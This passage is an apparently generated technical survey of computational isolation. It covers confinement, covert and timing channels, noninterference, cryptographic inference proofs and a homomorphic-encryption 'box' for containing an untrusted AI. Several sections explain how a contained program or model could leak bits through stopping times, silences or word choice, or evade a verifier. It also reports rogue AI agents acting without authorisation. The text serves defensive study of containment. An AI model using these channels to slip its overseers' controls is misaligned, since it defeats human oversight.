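# Physical and cryptographic guarantees that a computation stayed isolated

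## What it means for a computation to stay isolated

A computation is isolated when nothing passes between it and its surroundings except through permitted channels. For example, a payroll program that may read one file of salaries and write one file of payslips is isolated if it has no other influence on anything outside and nobody outside can look into it or alter it while it runs. People who shared the first time-sharing computers with strangers in the 1960s needed this isolation, and so do people who rent space in a data centre now.

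Cryptographers have devised ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, and ways to split a computation among several parties so that none of them sees the whole. Chip makers build processors that issue signed reports about the software they are running. Researchers have proved mathematically that particular pieces of isolation software keep programs apart, and organisations with highly sensitive information put machines in shielded rooms with no network connection. These methods protect different people against different threats. Much also depends on the verifier, the person or body that wants to know whether the computation stayed isolated. An owner standing beside the machine can check a good deal that a distant customer or a foreign inspector must take on trust.

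Developers of AI models also care about isolation because they do not fully trust the programs they run. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that misaligned behaviour, roughly behaviour a model's developers did not intend, can turn into consequential actions in the real world. As of 26 September 2026, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its AI agents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) points out that a notice does not necessarily mean an agent broke into anything.

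### The confinement problem

Discussions of isolation usually start with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who gives data to a program, the "service", that somebody else wrote and owns. Protection systems of the time could already keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service might still fail to do what its owner advertised, or it might pass the customer's data to its owner. If the service computes wrongly, the customer can use the wrong outputs to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent the leak by running the service so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

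Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message. A less obvious leak is the bill, since the owner must receive a copy and the amount can carry information. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which a program running alongside will detect as a change in speed.

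Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels run through anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outside program can read, at once or later. Legitimate channels have a proper job of carrying something out, as the bill does, and the extra information rides along. Covert channels are paths not meant for communication at all, like the effect on the machine's speed. (Later writers often count storage channels as covert too, and nobody has drawn the border very neatly.)

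Lampson used the term total isolation for a rule that forbids a confined program to call any other program. He rejected the rule as impractical because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information, and because the operating system also allocates memory and processor time without being called. A looser rule lets the confined program call other programs that are either confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it. In this field, it is called a trusted component, meaning a part that the verifier cannot check and whose failure would break the guarantee.

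An operating system deserves that trust only if it blocks every channel, so its designers need a list of the channels. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His note's argument that confinement is achievable therefore holds only if its few examples cover every kind of channel, and he offered it as no more than a plausibility argument.

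The proposed solution for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, decides what goes into the channel. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, the customer can calculate the amount from a published price list, and the service can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's outward behaviour match the caller's specification, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This can use a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit the channel's capacity.

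### Ten bits from a stopping time

A limit of that sort needs a unit, and the usual one is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a program has no network connection, and that somebody has checked its printed answer for hidden content. The program may finish in any of 1,024 different seconds, and an observer outside has a clock good enough to tell them apart. Program and observer share a numbered list of 1,024 messages. By stopping in second 613, the program sends message 613. A free choice among N distinguishable outcomes carries log2(N) bits, so the program can send

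log2(1,024) = 10 bits per run.

This is a timing channel, which Shmatikov defines in his lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

Ten bits are too few for a document but enough to identify a city from a list. Over thirteen runs, a program could leak a 128-bit encryption key if it can keep track of which part to send next. Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, makes this harder. If an operator releases answers only at four fixed times, the timing of each answer can still carry log2(4) = 2 bits. Holding every answer until the end of the period removes this leak, unless the program may also fail to finish, in which case the observer can distinguish two outcomes and learn one bit. Noise in the observer's clock is a limited defence.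 Lampson noted that as long as the program's effect on what the observer sees is not exactly zero, a suitable encoding will get the information through reliably, if perhaps very slowly.

A covert channel has a deliberate sender, whereas a side channel is unintended leakage from a running machine, such as heat, radio emission or power use, that may let an outsider learn what even an honest program is doing. The same physical effect can serve as either. A program's running time is a side channel if an honest program takes longer to process some passwords than others, and a covert channel if a dishonest program slows down on purpose to send a message.

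### Noninterference

Lampson listed leaks and gave some rules for stopping them, but did not define exactly what it means for a system to have none. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave an exact definition that does not refer to channels. It models a system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and the current state determines what each user sees. One group of users is noninterfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see.

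The definition works by comparing two runs. Write down everything that all the parties do, in order. Now strike out every command that came from the isolated program and run the shortened list from the same initial state. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the striking-out "purging". In a notation somewhat simpler than either work uses, the program does not interfere with an outsider if

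view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)), for every sequence of commands *w*.

Here *w* is the full list, purge(*w*) is the list without the program's commands, and "view" is what the outsider sees after the machine has worked through the list. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file. Suppose the program can create, write, modify and delete a file F that did not exist at the start, and the outsider can ask whether F exists. The answer in the purged run is no, so it must also be no in the full run, even if the program has just created F. If the answer is yes, the program has sent the outsider one bit.

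Because the definition must hold for every sequence, it covers whatever the program might do, regardless of the program's intentions. A record of one run therefore cannot show isolation, since it contains only one side of one of the required comparisons.

The weakness of this definition is that it depends on what "view" includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains all the information the system gives to users. They remark that users can presumably also learn things outside the system, but they do not try to describe how. If "view" includes the text of the answer but not the second in which it arrives, the earlier program with 1,024 possible stopping times can satisfy the equation for every *w* and still leak ten bits a run. Power use and heat raise the same difficulty. A proof of noninterference therefore covers only a stated list of things an outsider can observe.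 Somebody has to draw up that list, so Lampson's problem of enumerating channels remains.

The plain definition is also too strict for most uses, because a program that can't affect what anybody sees is useless. People usually want isolation except through a permitted channel, which turned out to be surprisingly hard to define. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. The body of each plaintext message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes around it through a bypass, because the network's switches must be able to read it. The plaintext side affects the network side, but it must do so only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

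Goguen and Meseguer tried in 1982 to define isolation that lets information pass only by a permitted route, but their definition was incorrect, as they recognised in a later paper. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition, which considers the whole sequence of actions that follow a given one. Under it, an action on the plaintext side may affect the network side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. Rushby then argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for checking systems against their definition was wrong, and published a replacement with a computer-checked proof. It took about ten years to get from a definition of complete isolation to one that allows permitted routes.

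Rushby notes that even the repaired definition specifies only which components information must pass through, not what those components should do. A bypass that forwards anything resembling a header will also forward a secret written in the form of a header. Lampson's example of the bill raises the same problem. Whoever permits a channel has to limit what it can carry, as well as show that no other channel exists.

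### Containment and shielding from outsiders

Isolation can mean containment or shielding. Containment keeps the program from affecting the outside or passing information to it, except as permitted. Shielding keeps people and programs outside from reading or altering what happens inside. Lampson mentions both, since the customer needs protection from the service, and the service, which may hold trade secrets or private data, needs protection from the customer. He then sets aside the service's protection.

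A system can have either containment or shielding without the other. Suppose a laboratory runs an untrusted program on a machine with no network connection, inside a sandbox (software that restricts what a program can touch), and lets out only a yes or a no, at a fixed time. If the sandbox holds, the program is contained. But it isn't shielded from the laboratory's staff, who can stop it, read its memory, change a number and start it again. Inspecting the program gives the staff information about it, but this doesn't break containment because they have permitted that channel.

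Suppose a hospital rents a processor with an enclave, a hardware-protected region that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter. The hospital runs a diagnosis program in the enclave, with an ordinary internet connection. If the enclave works, the owner of the data centre can neither see the patients' records nor tamper with the program. The program has shielding but no containment, because nothing prevents it from sending the records to anyone.

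Vendors and researchers use words like "isolated" and "secure" for both containment and shielding, which makes the two easy to confuse. They are also mathematically related. Swapping the roles in the equation, so that purging removes the outsiders' commands and "view" means what the program sees, gives a guarantee that outsiders cannot alter the computation. Shielding against reading is different because it must stop information from travelling outwards, as containment does, but the effort comes from an outsider trying to look in rather than from the program trying to send something out. Encrypting a machine's memory may therefore defeat the outsider but do nothing about a program that signals by when it stops. Shielding can even interfere with containment, since a verifier who cannot read what a program is doing may also be unable to tell what it is sending.

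### Correct results and good behaviour

Isolation and correct execution are separate properties. A program that adds two and two and prints five can be perfectly isolated, and a machine that never outputs anything satisfies the noninterference equation. Software can also do exactly what its designers specified and still leak information. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of the *proper* functioning of a system's trusted computing base, the parts on which its security depends. For example, two programs that share a processor slow each other down because the operating system is dividing it between them as it should, so fixing bugs will not remove this kind of channel.

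Isolation also does not make a program well behaved. If an isolated program is allowed to output computer code, that code may contain a deliberate flaw, which takes the harm outside the boundary when someone installs the code elsewhere. Conversely, a harmless program with unrestricted internet access is not isolated. Lampson described confinement as a constraint on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. A program that works without this constraint may fail under it.

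### Hashes, keys and signatures

Many methods for securing or checking isolation rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called the file's hash. Changing a single letter of the file gives a quite different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Someone who knows the correct hash of a program can therefore check that a copy is exact without having the original.

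In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, so two parties do not need to share a secret in advance. A digital signature also uses a key pair. The private key's holder computes the signature from the message, usually from its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. All of these tools depend on hardness assumptions, which are unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved with any feasible amount of computing.

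A valid signature is good evidence that someone with the private key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true. If a machine signs a report that it ran a program with no network connection, the signature helps the verifier detect whether the report was forged or altered on the way. The verifier still has to trust whichever part of the machine checked for a connection, and everyone who might have obtained the key.

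## Verifiable evidence and assurance that rests on trust

A customer can check evidence that a computation stayed isolated, or trust the people who designed, built and ran the machine. Most customers do some of each, and security evaluators call both "assurance". The Common Criteria (2022), a standard for evaluating security products published by agencies of twelve countries, defines assurance as "grounds for confidence that a target of evaluation" (the product under test) meets its security functional requirements (the protections it must provide).

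This definition covers grounds of any kind, from a mathematical proof to a site visit. Two narrower terms are more useful for questions about isolation. Verifiable evidence is something that a verifier can check and that would probably look different if isolation had failed. Assurance, in the narrow sense, means grounds for confidence that depend on trusting a design, a maker or an operator.

Probability theory gives "probably look different" an exact meaning. If E is what the verifier sees, the strength of E as evidence of isolation is

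P(E if isolation held) / P(E if isolation failed).

The strength of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if isolation held, divided by the probability of seeing it if isolation failed. By Bayes' rule, a verifier who sees the evidence should multiply their prior odds that isolation held by this ratio. Suppose a machine's case has a seal that stays intact in 99 of 100 undisturbed runs but in only 5 of 100 break-ins. An intact seal then has a strength of 0.99/0.05, or about 20, and turns even odds into odds of about 20 to 1. A certificate praising the machine's design has a strength of 1, because it would be there whether or not anything leaked during the run. The certificate may still be a good reason to start with high odds.

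Three questions help to sort evidence from assurance:

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. What must the verifier trust without being able to check it?
3. Would the evidence look different had isolation failed?

A Common Criteria certificate attests that a product met particular requirements under particular test methods. The standard warns that an evaluation has meaning only in relation to those requirements and methods, and that a poor choice of either can make the result meaningless. It does not cover the mathematical quality of encryption algorithms or most of what an operator does with staff, buildings and procedures. The buyer has to trust the evaluators, trust the maker to ship the same product it submitted, and trust the operator to set it up properly. A leak during a later run would not change the certificate.

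### What one run can establish

Noninterference is the property that an outsider would observe the same thing whatever the isolated program did. It is defined by comparing runs with one another. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such properties.

1. A system is the set of all the runs it could produce. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states that the system goes through.
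2. Some rules apply to runs one at a time. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is an example. Anyone with a full record of a run can tell whether that run broke the rule.
3. Noninterference is a different kind of rule. It allows a run with secret inputs only if the same system could also produce a run without them that looks the same to the outsider.
4. The same run can therefore belong to one system that satisfies noninterference and to another that violates it.
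5. A verifier who has only the record of that run cannot tell which system produced it, so the record cannot establish noninterference.

A program that always prints 0 and a program that prints a secret bit leave the same record when the secret is 0. Both records show a secret 0 and a printed 0, even though the first program is isolated and the second leaks the secret.

The last step depends on the verifier having only the record. A verifier who also has the program's code, and good reason to believe the machine ran it, can draw conclusions about runs that never happened, as researchers do when they prove an operating-system kernel correct. But the evidence that the machine ran the code has to come from outside the record.

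Strictly, one record cannot refute noninterference either, since a program that printed 1 when the secret was 1 may always print 1. In practice, a single run can still be strong evidence of a leak. If someone chose a 128-bit key at random and the program printed it, the chance that it did so without using the key is 1 in 2^128. Output that doesn't show the key is much weaker evidence of isolation, because a program built to leak can disguise the key as harmless output.

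Two runs allow a stricter test. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy *k*-safety if *k* finite runs are always enough to show a violation. Observational determinism, a close relative of noninterference, requires a system to look deterministic to the outsider. Two runs show a violation if they look the same to the outsider at the start and different later. To collect such a pair, an observer has to be able to reset the system and start it again, which someone who only receives a log of one past run can't do.

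Two runs can refute the policy, but proving it by testing would require every possible run. A program that reads a 64-bit secret has 2^64 possible secrets, and trying a million a second would take about 585,000 years. Analysts therefore reason about the program instead of testing it. In a method called self-composition, they join the program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed, then prove that if the outsider's variables match in both copies at the start, they match at the end, whatever the secret variables contain. Clarkson and Schneider extended the idea by showing that any *k*-safety policy for a system is equivalent to an ordinary one-run rule for *k* copies of it side by side. The usual formal languages for specifying a system's behaviour can refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced two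 that can compare several.

A product can also leak a secret even when its design satisfies an isolation policy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies a policy that requires only this. If a programmer builds a version that always outputs the secret, the design permits every run, yet each run leaks the bit. Rules that can be checked on each run separately still hold when a product allows only some of the behaviors its design permits. Many isolation policies can fail in that case, so a verifier who trusts the design may still have no grounds for trusting the product.

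### A complete log of the boundary

An operator can verify some isolation claims from a log of a single run, without knowing what would have happened in other runs. If the log accurately records everything that crossed the boundary and contains only permitted messages, then nothing else crossed it. For example, a complete and accurate record of a cable's traffic is enough to check the claim "No packet left through this cable" for that run.

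To show that a computation stayed isolated, a log would have to cover every channel out of the machine, but it covers only the channels on a list. Even a perfect record of network traffic omits the machine's heat and power use, which can also leak information. The log therefore does not solve Lampson's problem of finding every channel, and the verifier has to trust whoever drew up the list as well as the recorder.

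Silence or timing can carry a message even on a channel that the log covers perfectly. Suppose a program may send nothing but one fixed status signal each minute. It can send the signal or stay silent each time, so an hour allows 2^60 possible patterns, which can carry up to 60 bits. The log would contain only permitted signals. The meaning of a gap to the outsider depends on the conditions under which the program would have sent a signal instead, and the log doesn't record those because they concern other runs.

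An hour with no missed signals can also carry information. Suppose the program would have skipped the noon signal if the answer to a secret question were yes, and the outsider thought yes and no equally likely. When the signal arrives on time, the outsider learns that the answer is no, which is one bit of information. In general, seeing that an event of probability *p* did not happen gives −log2(1 − *p*) bits, which is 1 bit for *p* = 1/2 and about 0.0014 bits for *p* = 1/1,000.

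The operator can remove the program's choice by having a separate device send the signal every minute, whatever the program does. This is a version of Lampson's masking. The case for isolation then depends on the device's construction, and the verifier has to ask the three questions about that.

### Thompson's compiler

A reader can inspect every line of a program's source code and still miss a backdoor, because the machine runs an executable that a compiler produces from that source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler so that it added a backdoor to the login program of the Unix operating system, and added the alteration itself to any new copy of the compiler. He could then delete the alteration from the compiler's source code, and new copies of the compiler would still contain it and add the backdoor to the login program.

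*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Karger and Schell had already pointed out the possibility in a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system. It also reports that Thompson tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, and that he later gave assurances that it had not left the laboratory.

In this case the claim is that the program has no backdoor, and the evidence is that a reading of its source found none. This is useful evidence against a backdoor that a programmer wrote into the source. Its strength is 1 against a backdoor added by a corrupt compiler, because the source would look the same whether or not the compiler added one. Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels, and that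 a well-installed flaw in microcode, the built-in instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

Wheeler answered with a test that uses a second compiler from a different source. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The verifier first translates that source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler whose executable will usually differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should *behave* identically. The verifier then uses the new compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect is honest, the result should match its executable bit for bit. (Where a different compiler produced the suspect, the first step uses that parent's source instead.)

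A self-reproducing alteration will cause a mismatch unless the second compilation reproduces it too. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the test on four compilers, including GCC, a large industrial compiler, and a small one with a deliberate corruption. The method assumes, among other things, that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source only if the hardware underneath behaves correctly, and somebody still has to read the source. But different verifiers can repeat the test with different second compilers, and an attacker must corrupt every one of those tests to stay hidden. Wheeler's test lets users check the match between source and executable, which they previously had to take on trust from the compiler's maker.

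### Proofs that a model produced an answer

Customers of hosted AI models usually can't inspect the program. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider can run a cheap model and pass off its answer as an expensive model's. A cryptographic proof that a given output came from a given model can prevent this. A proof is succinct if it is much smaller than a record of the whole computation, and zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

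The method starts with a table of every intermediate number in the computation, along with the equations that should connect them. If the output is wrong, at least one equation fails, but a spot check would almost certainly miss one failure among billions. The prover therefore encodes the table as polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1) so that two polynomials are identical exactly when all the equations hold. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from *N* possibilities, it accepts a false claim with probability at most *d*/*N*. With a degree of 2^20 (about a million) and 2^124 possible points, that probability is at most 2^−104.

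A prover who knew the point in advance could tailor the polynomials to it, so the prover must first publish a hash that fixes the whole table. In practical systems, the "random" point is a hash of everything the prover has published so far, so the verifier doesn't need to send any challenges.

This argument does not depend on the prover's machine. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) treats the server as the adversary and calculates an error of 2^−103 for the interactive form of the proof. By the same analysis, a server that computes 2^60 hashes has about a 1 in 2^43 chance of finding one that lets a false proof pass, provided the hash function behaves like a random one. The verifier still needs a trustworthy hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute this hash. The verifier also converts the text into tokens, the word fragments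 that a model processes, and supplies a fresh random number called a nonce, which determines any random choices the model makes.

Proving has become much faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes about 22 seconds on a CPU to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. By November 2026, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. In the runs Solberg measured, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

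In the same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Solberg reports a speed of about 111 tokens a second on one processor, for a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 16 billion per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Researchers are also working on proofs of training. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as models grew from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

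These proofs apply to a modified model. Ordinary inference uses rounded arithmetic whose results can change with the order of operations, so Solberg proves the computation of a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text.

A valid proof is extremely strong evidence that this model produces this answer from this prompt, but it is no evidence of containment. Sable's formal statement covers only the hash of the weights, the rules for choosing tokens and stopping, the prompt, the output and the nonce. It does not mention network connections. Suppose two servers run the same software, except that one also sends a copy of the prompt to a stranger. Both can produce valid proofs. If the model always picks its most likely token, the proof depends only on the statement, as Solberg notes, so the two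 proofs are identical and their likelihood ratio as evidence of containment is exactly 1. The server can even store a proof and reuse it when the same prompt comes back, so the proof doesn't establish that the machine did any computing that day.

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. These proofs would suit a rule about which model gave an answer, but a rule against a model communicating with the outside would need other evidence.

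The proof limits what a dishonest server can hide in the answer. In Sable, the weights, prompt, rules and nonce determine every token, including the last, so the server cannot hide a message in its choice of words. By Solberg's account, FlashProve does not check random choices of token, and a reply that the server has cut short still passes verification, so a server could send information by choosing where to stop. With either system, the server can also refuse to answer or answer late. If the untrusted program is the model, the proof may not help at all, because a model whose weights make it hide secrets in its replies will do so even when the computation is correct.

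Proofs can leak information about a model's weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights, so the current version is only for models whose weights are public. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

### Different verifiers, different evidence

The strength of evidence depends on who is assessing it. Suppose a company runs its model on a hospital's question, under an international agreement that the machine will communicate with nobody else. The company, the hospital and a foreign inspector all want to know whether the machine communicated with anyone else.

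Suppose a company's staff installed a recorder on the network cable and know that nobody edited its log. If they expect a clean log 99% of the time when isolation holds and 10% of the time when it fails, the strength of a clean log as evidence of isolation is 0.99/0.10 for them, or about 10. An inspector who suspects the company receives the same file. A company that had cheated would hand over a clean log every time, so for the inspector the strength is 0.99/1, or about 1, which means the log is almost no evidence of isolation.

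The hospital has the answer and perhaps a proof like Solberg's. Since the hospital picked the nonce, it knows the company did not choose the random numbers behind the answer. The inspector can check the same proof, but cannot rule out that the hospital and the company tried many nonces together until they got an answer they liked. The check also requires the full prompt and answer, which the hospital may not be allowed to show a foreign official. A signed report from the machine about its own software would help whichever of the two trusts the chip's maker.

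*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting about checking AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. The topics included recomputation and analog sensors. Recomputation, in which inspectors rerun the work on their own machine, has the same limitation as a proof, since the answer will match whether or not the original machine leaked data. A sensor that the inspector supplied and guarded could provide the evidence that the company's log does not. But the company might well refuse to allow it in the machine room, because it would have to trust the inspector not to use the sensor to carry information out.

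## Running an untrusted program under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it. Its usual purpose is privacy. For example, a hospital can send encrypted records to a data centre, which computes an encrypted result and returns it for the hospital to decrypt. The data centre is the evaluator, the party that computes without holding the key. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, traces the idea to a 1978 proposal by Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, who could not find a secure scheme. In 2009, Gentry published the first secure scheme that could handle any computation.

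A year later, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) suggested using the same mathematics to contain a dangerous program. The owner encrypts the program itself, and a machine runs it in encrypted form. If nobody watching the machine can tell the program from a harmless one, the program cannot have any effect they could notice.

### The four operations

Public-key encryption has three operations, and a homomorphic scheme adds evaluation:

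1. Key generation produces a public key and a matching secret key.
2. Encryption uses the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext.
3. Evaluation takes the public key, a function *f* and the ciphertexts of some messages, and produces a ciphertext of the result of applying *f* to those messages.
4. Decryption uses the secret key to recover a message from its ciphertext.

If the ciphertexts c₁, …, cₜ encrypt the messages m₁, …, mₜ, the operations must satisfy

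Decrypt(secret key, Evaluate(public key, *f*, c₁, …, cₜ)) = *f*(m₁, …, mₜ).

A scheme is fully homomorphic if this works for every *f*. An evaluator could satisfy the equation without computing anything, by attaching a description of *f* to the ciphertexts and sending everything back, leaving the key holder to decrypt the inputs and compute *f*. Gentry rules this out by requiring that the result be no larger than a fresh ciphertext and no harder to decrypt, however complicated *f* is. This requirement only saves the hospital work, but containment depends on it, because without it the key holder might end up running the untrusted program unencrypted.

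The evaluator only needs to add and multiply bits, where 1 + 1 counts as 0, because any computation of limited length can be built from these two operations. A scheme that can add and multiply encrypted bits indefinitely can therefore carry out any such computation.

The scheme's ciphertexts must be indistinguishable. In the test for this, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random, and guesses which it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The scheme is secure if every feasible attacker succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is negligible in the security parameter λ, which sets the length of the keys. Negligible means that ε shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every constant *k* as λ grows. Encryption has to be randomized, since otherwise an attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which ciphertext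 matched.

This definition does not mention evaluation. Anyone can evaluate using only public information, so an attacker who does so learns nothing they could not already have learned from the ciphertexts. No one has proved any such scheme secure without assuming that some problem is hard to solve, usually a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### A toy scheme with whole numbers

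Gentry's first scheme used lattices, but *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, 2010) describes one built from ordinary arithmetic. The following toy version is insecure because its key is small enough to guess.

The secret key is *p* = 101. To encrypt a bit, choose whole numbers *r* and *q* at random and compute

*c* = bit + 2*r* + *pq*.

To decrypt, divide *c* by 101 and keep the remainder, then divide that by 2 and keep the remainder again:

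bit = (*c* mod 101) mod 2.

| Step | Ciphertext | Remainder mod 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 with *r* = 3, *q* = 7 | 714 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 with *r* = 2, *q* = 5 | 510 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the two ciphertexts | 1,224 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the two ciphertexts | 364,140 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by 510 again | 185,711,400 | 74 | 0 | 1 |

The part bit + 2*r* is the noise, the amount by which a ciphertext exceeds a multiple of 101. In 714 the noise is 7, and in 510 it is 5. Multiplying the two gives

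(7 + 101 × 7) × (5 + 101 × 5) = 35 + a multiple of 101,

so the product has noise 35. Since 35 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, as it should. Another multiplication by 510 raises the noise to 35 × 5 = 175. This is more than 101, so the division leaves 74 instead of 175. An odd number has become an even one and the answer is wrong, with nothing in the ciphertext to show it. (The actual scheme uses remainders between −*p*/2 and *p*/2, so its noise must stay below *p*/2.)

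The key holder lets other people encrypt by publishing a list of encryptions of 0, such as 307 = 4 + 101 × 3 and 810 = 2 + 101 × 8. Someone can then encrypt a 1 by adding it to randomly chosen numbers from the list. For example, 1 + 307 + 810 = 1,118, which leaves a remainder of 7 and decrypts to 1.

The same arithmetic makes ciphertexts easy to alter. Adding 1 to 714 gives 715, which leaves a remainder of 8 and decrypts to 0. An evaluator can flip the bit this way without knowing its value. Homomorphic encryption therefore keeps outsiders from reading a computation but does not stop an evaluator from tampering with it.

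### Noise and bootstrapping

Without noise, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of *p*, and anyone could find *p* as a common divisor of a few of them. With noise, an attacker has only near-multiples, from which *p* is believed to be hard to recover if the numbers are large enough. Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. In Gentry's example, fresh noise is λ bits long and the key is λ² bits long. With λ = 100, the noise starts at 100 bits and the key has 10,000, so multiplying about 100 fresh ciphertexts makes the noise about as long as the key, which is the limit for correct decryption. A useful program needs far longer chains of multiplications. In a later survey, *Computing on the edge of chaos*, Gentry wrote that all schemes at the time used essentially this noisy approach.

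The key holder could remove the noise by decrypting each ciphertext and encrypting it afresh. But then the key holder would have to take part throughout the run, and would be handling the program's contents unencrypted. Gentry's method, bootstrapping, lets the evaluator do the refreshing without learning the key:

1. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key.
2. The evaluator takes a noisy ciphertext *c*. Decryption is itself a short computation, with the secret key and *c* as its inputs.
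3. The evaluator carries out this computation homomorphically, using the encrypted key.
4. The result is a new ciphertext of the same bit. Decryption removes the old noise. Carrying it out under encryption adds new noise, but the amount does not depend on how noisy *c* was.

Bootstrapping works if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure, plus one more addition or multiplication, before the noise grows too large. According to Stanford Engineering's *Craig Gentry wins dissertation award*, Gentry thought of bootstrapping as an intern at IBM in the summer of 2008, after failing to stop the noise from obscuring the answers. Van Dijk and colleagues had to simplify their decryption procedure before their scheme could run it.

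Publishing an encryption of a key under that same key requires a further assumption, called circular security. The key holder can avoid it by using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but must then set the computation's maximum depth in advance. This limit matters little for containment, which requires a fixed length anyway.

### A program in a cryptographic box

Christiano imagined researchers who have built a powerful AI system and do not trust it. They would like it to design a "friendly" AI, meaning one that would reliably act in people's interests. They could cut the system off from every network and still have to run it on a computer, which gives off heat and radio waves, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence might do with those. The proposed remedy has six steps, of which the last is slightly simplified here:

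1. The owner generates the keys and keeps the secret key well away from the evaluator.
2. The owner encrypts the program, together with any data it needs.
3. The evaluator runs a public interpreter on the encrypted program. An interpreter is a program that takes another program's code as data and carries out its instructions. Anyone may read the interpreter, but the code it works on stays encrypted.
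4. After a fixed number of steps, the evaluator destroys the encrypted program and keeps its encrypted answer.
5. The evaluator runs an automatic check on the answer, also under encryption. The result is an encrypted 1 if the answer passes and an encrypted 0 if it fails.
6. The evaluator multiplies every bit of the answer by the result of the check, and the owner decrypts the product. An answer that failed comes out as a row of zeros.

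In the original version, the owner first decrypts the one bit that shows whether the answer passed. If it did, the answer is the code of a friendly AI. The evaluator then runs that code under encryption too, and the owner decrypts only its output. Christiano later described the method as a general way to quarantine dangerous code. It could also be used on ordinary problems whose answers are easy to check.

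One commenter objected that Barak and colleagues had proved that nobody can run encrypted source code without decrypting it. Christiano replied that their result was about obfuscation, which makes a program unintelligible but leaves its answers readable. Under homomorphic encryption, the answers are also encrypted, so only someone with the key can read them.

### From secrecy to containment

Encryption is designed for secrecy, and the argument that it also provides containment is a proof by contradiction:

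1. No feasible process without the secret key can distinguish an encryption of the untrusted program from an encryption of a harmless program of the same length.
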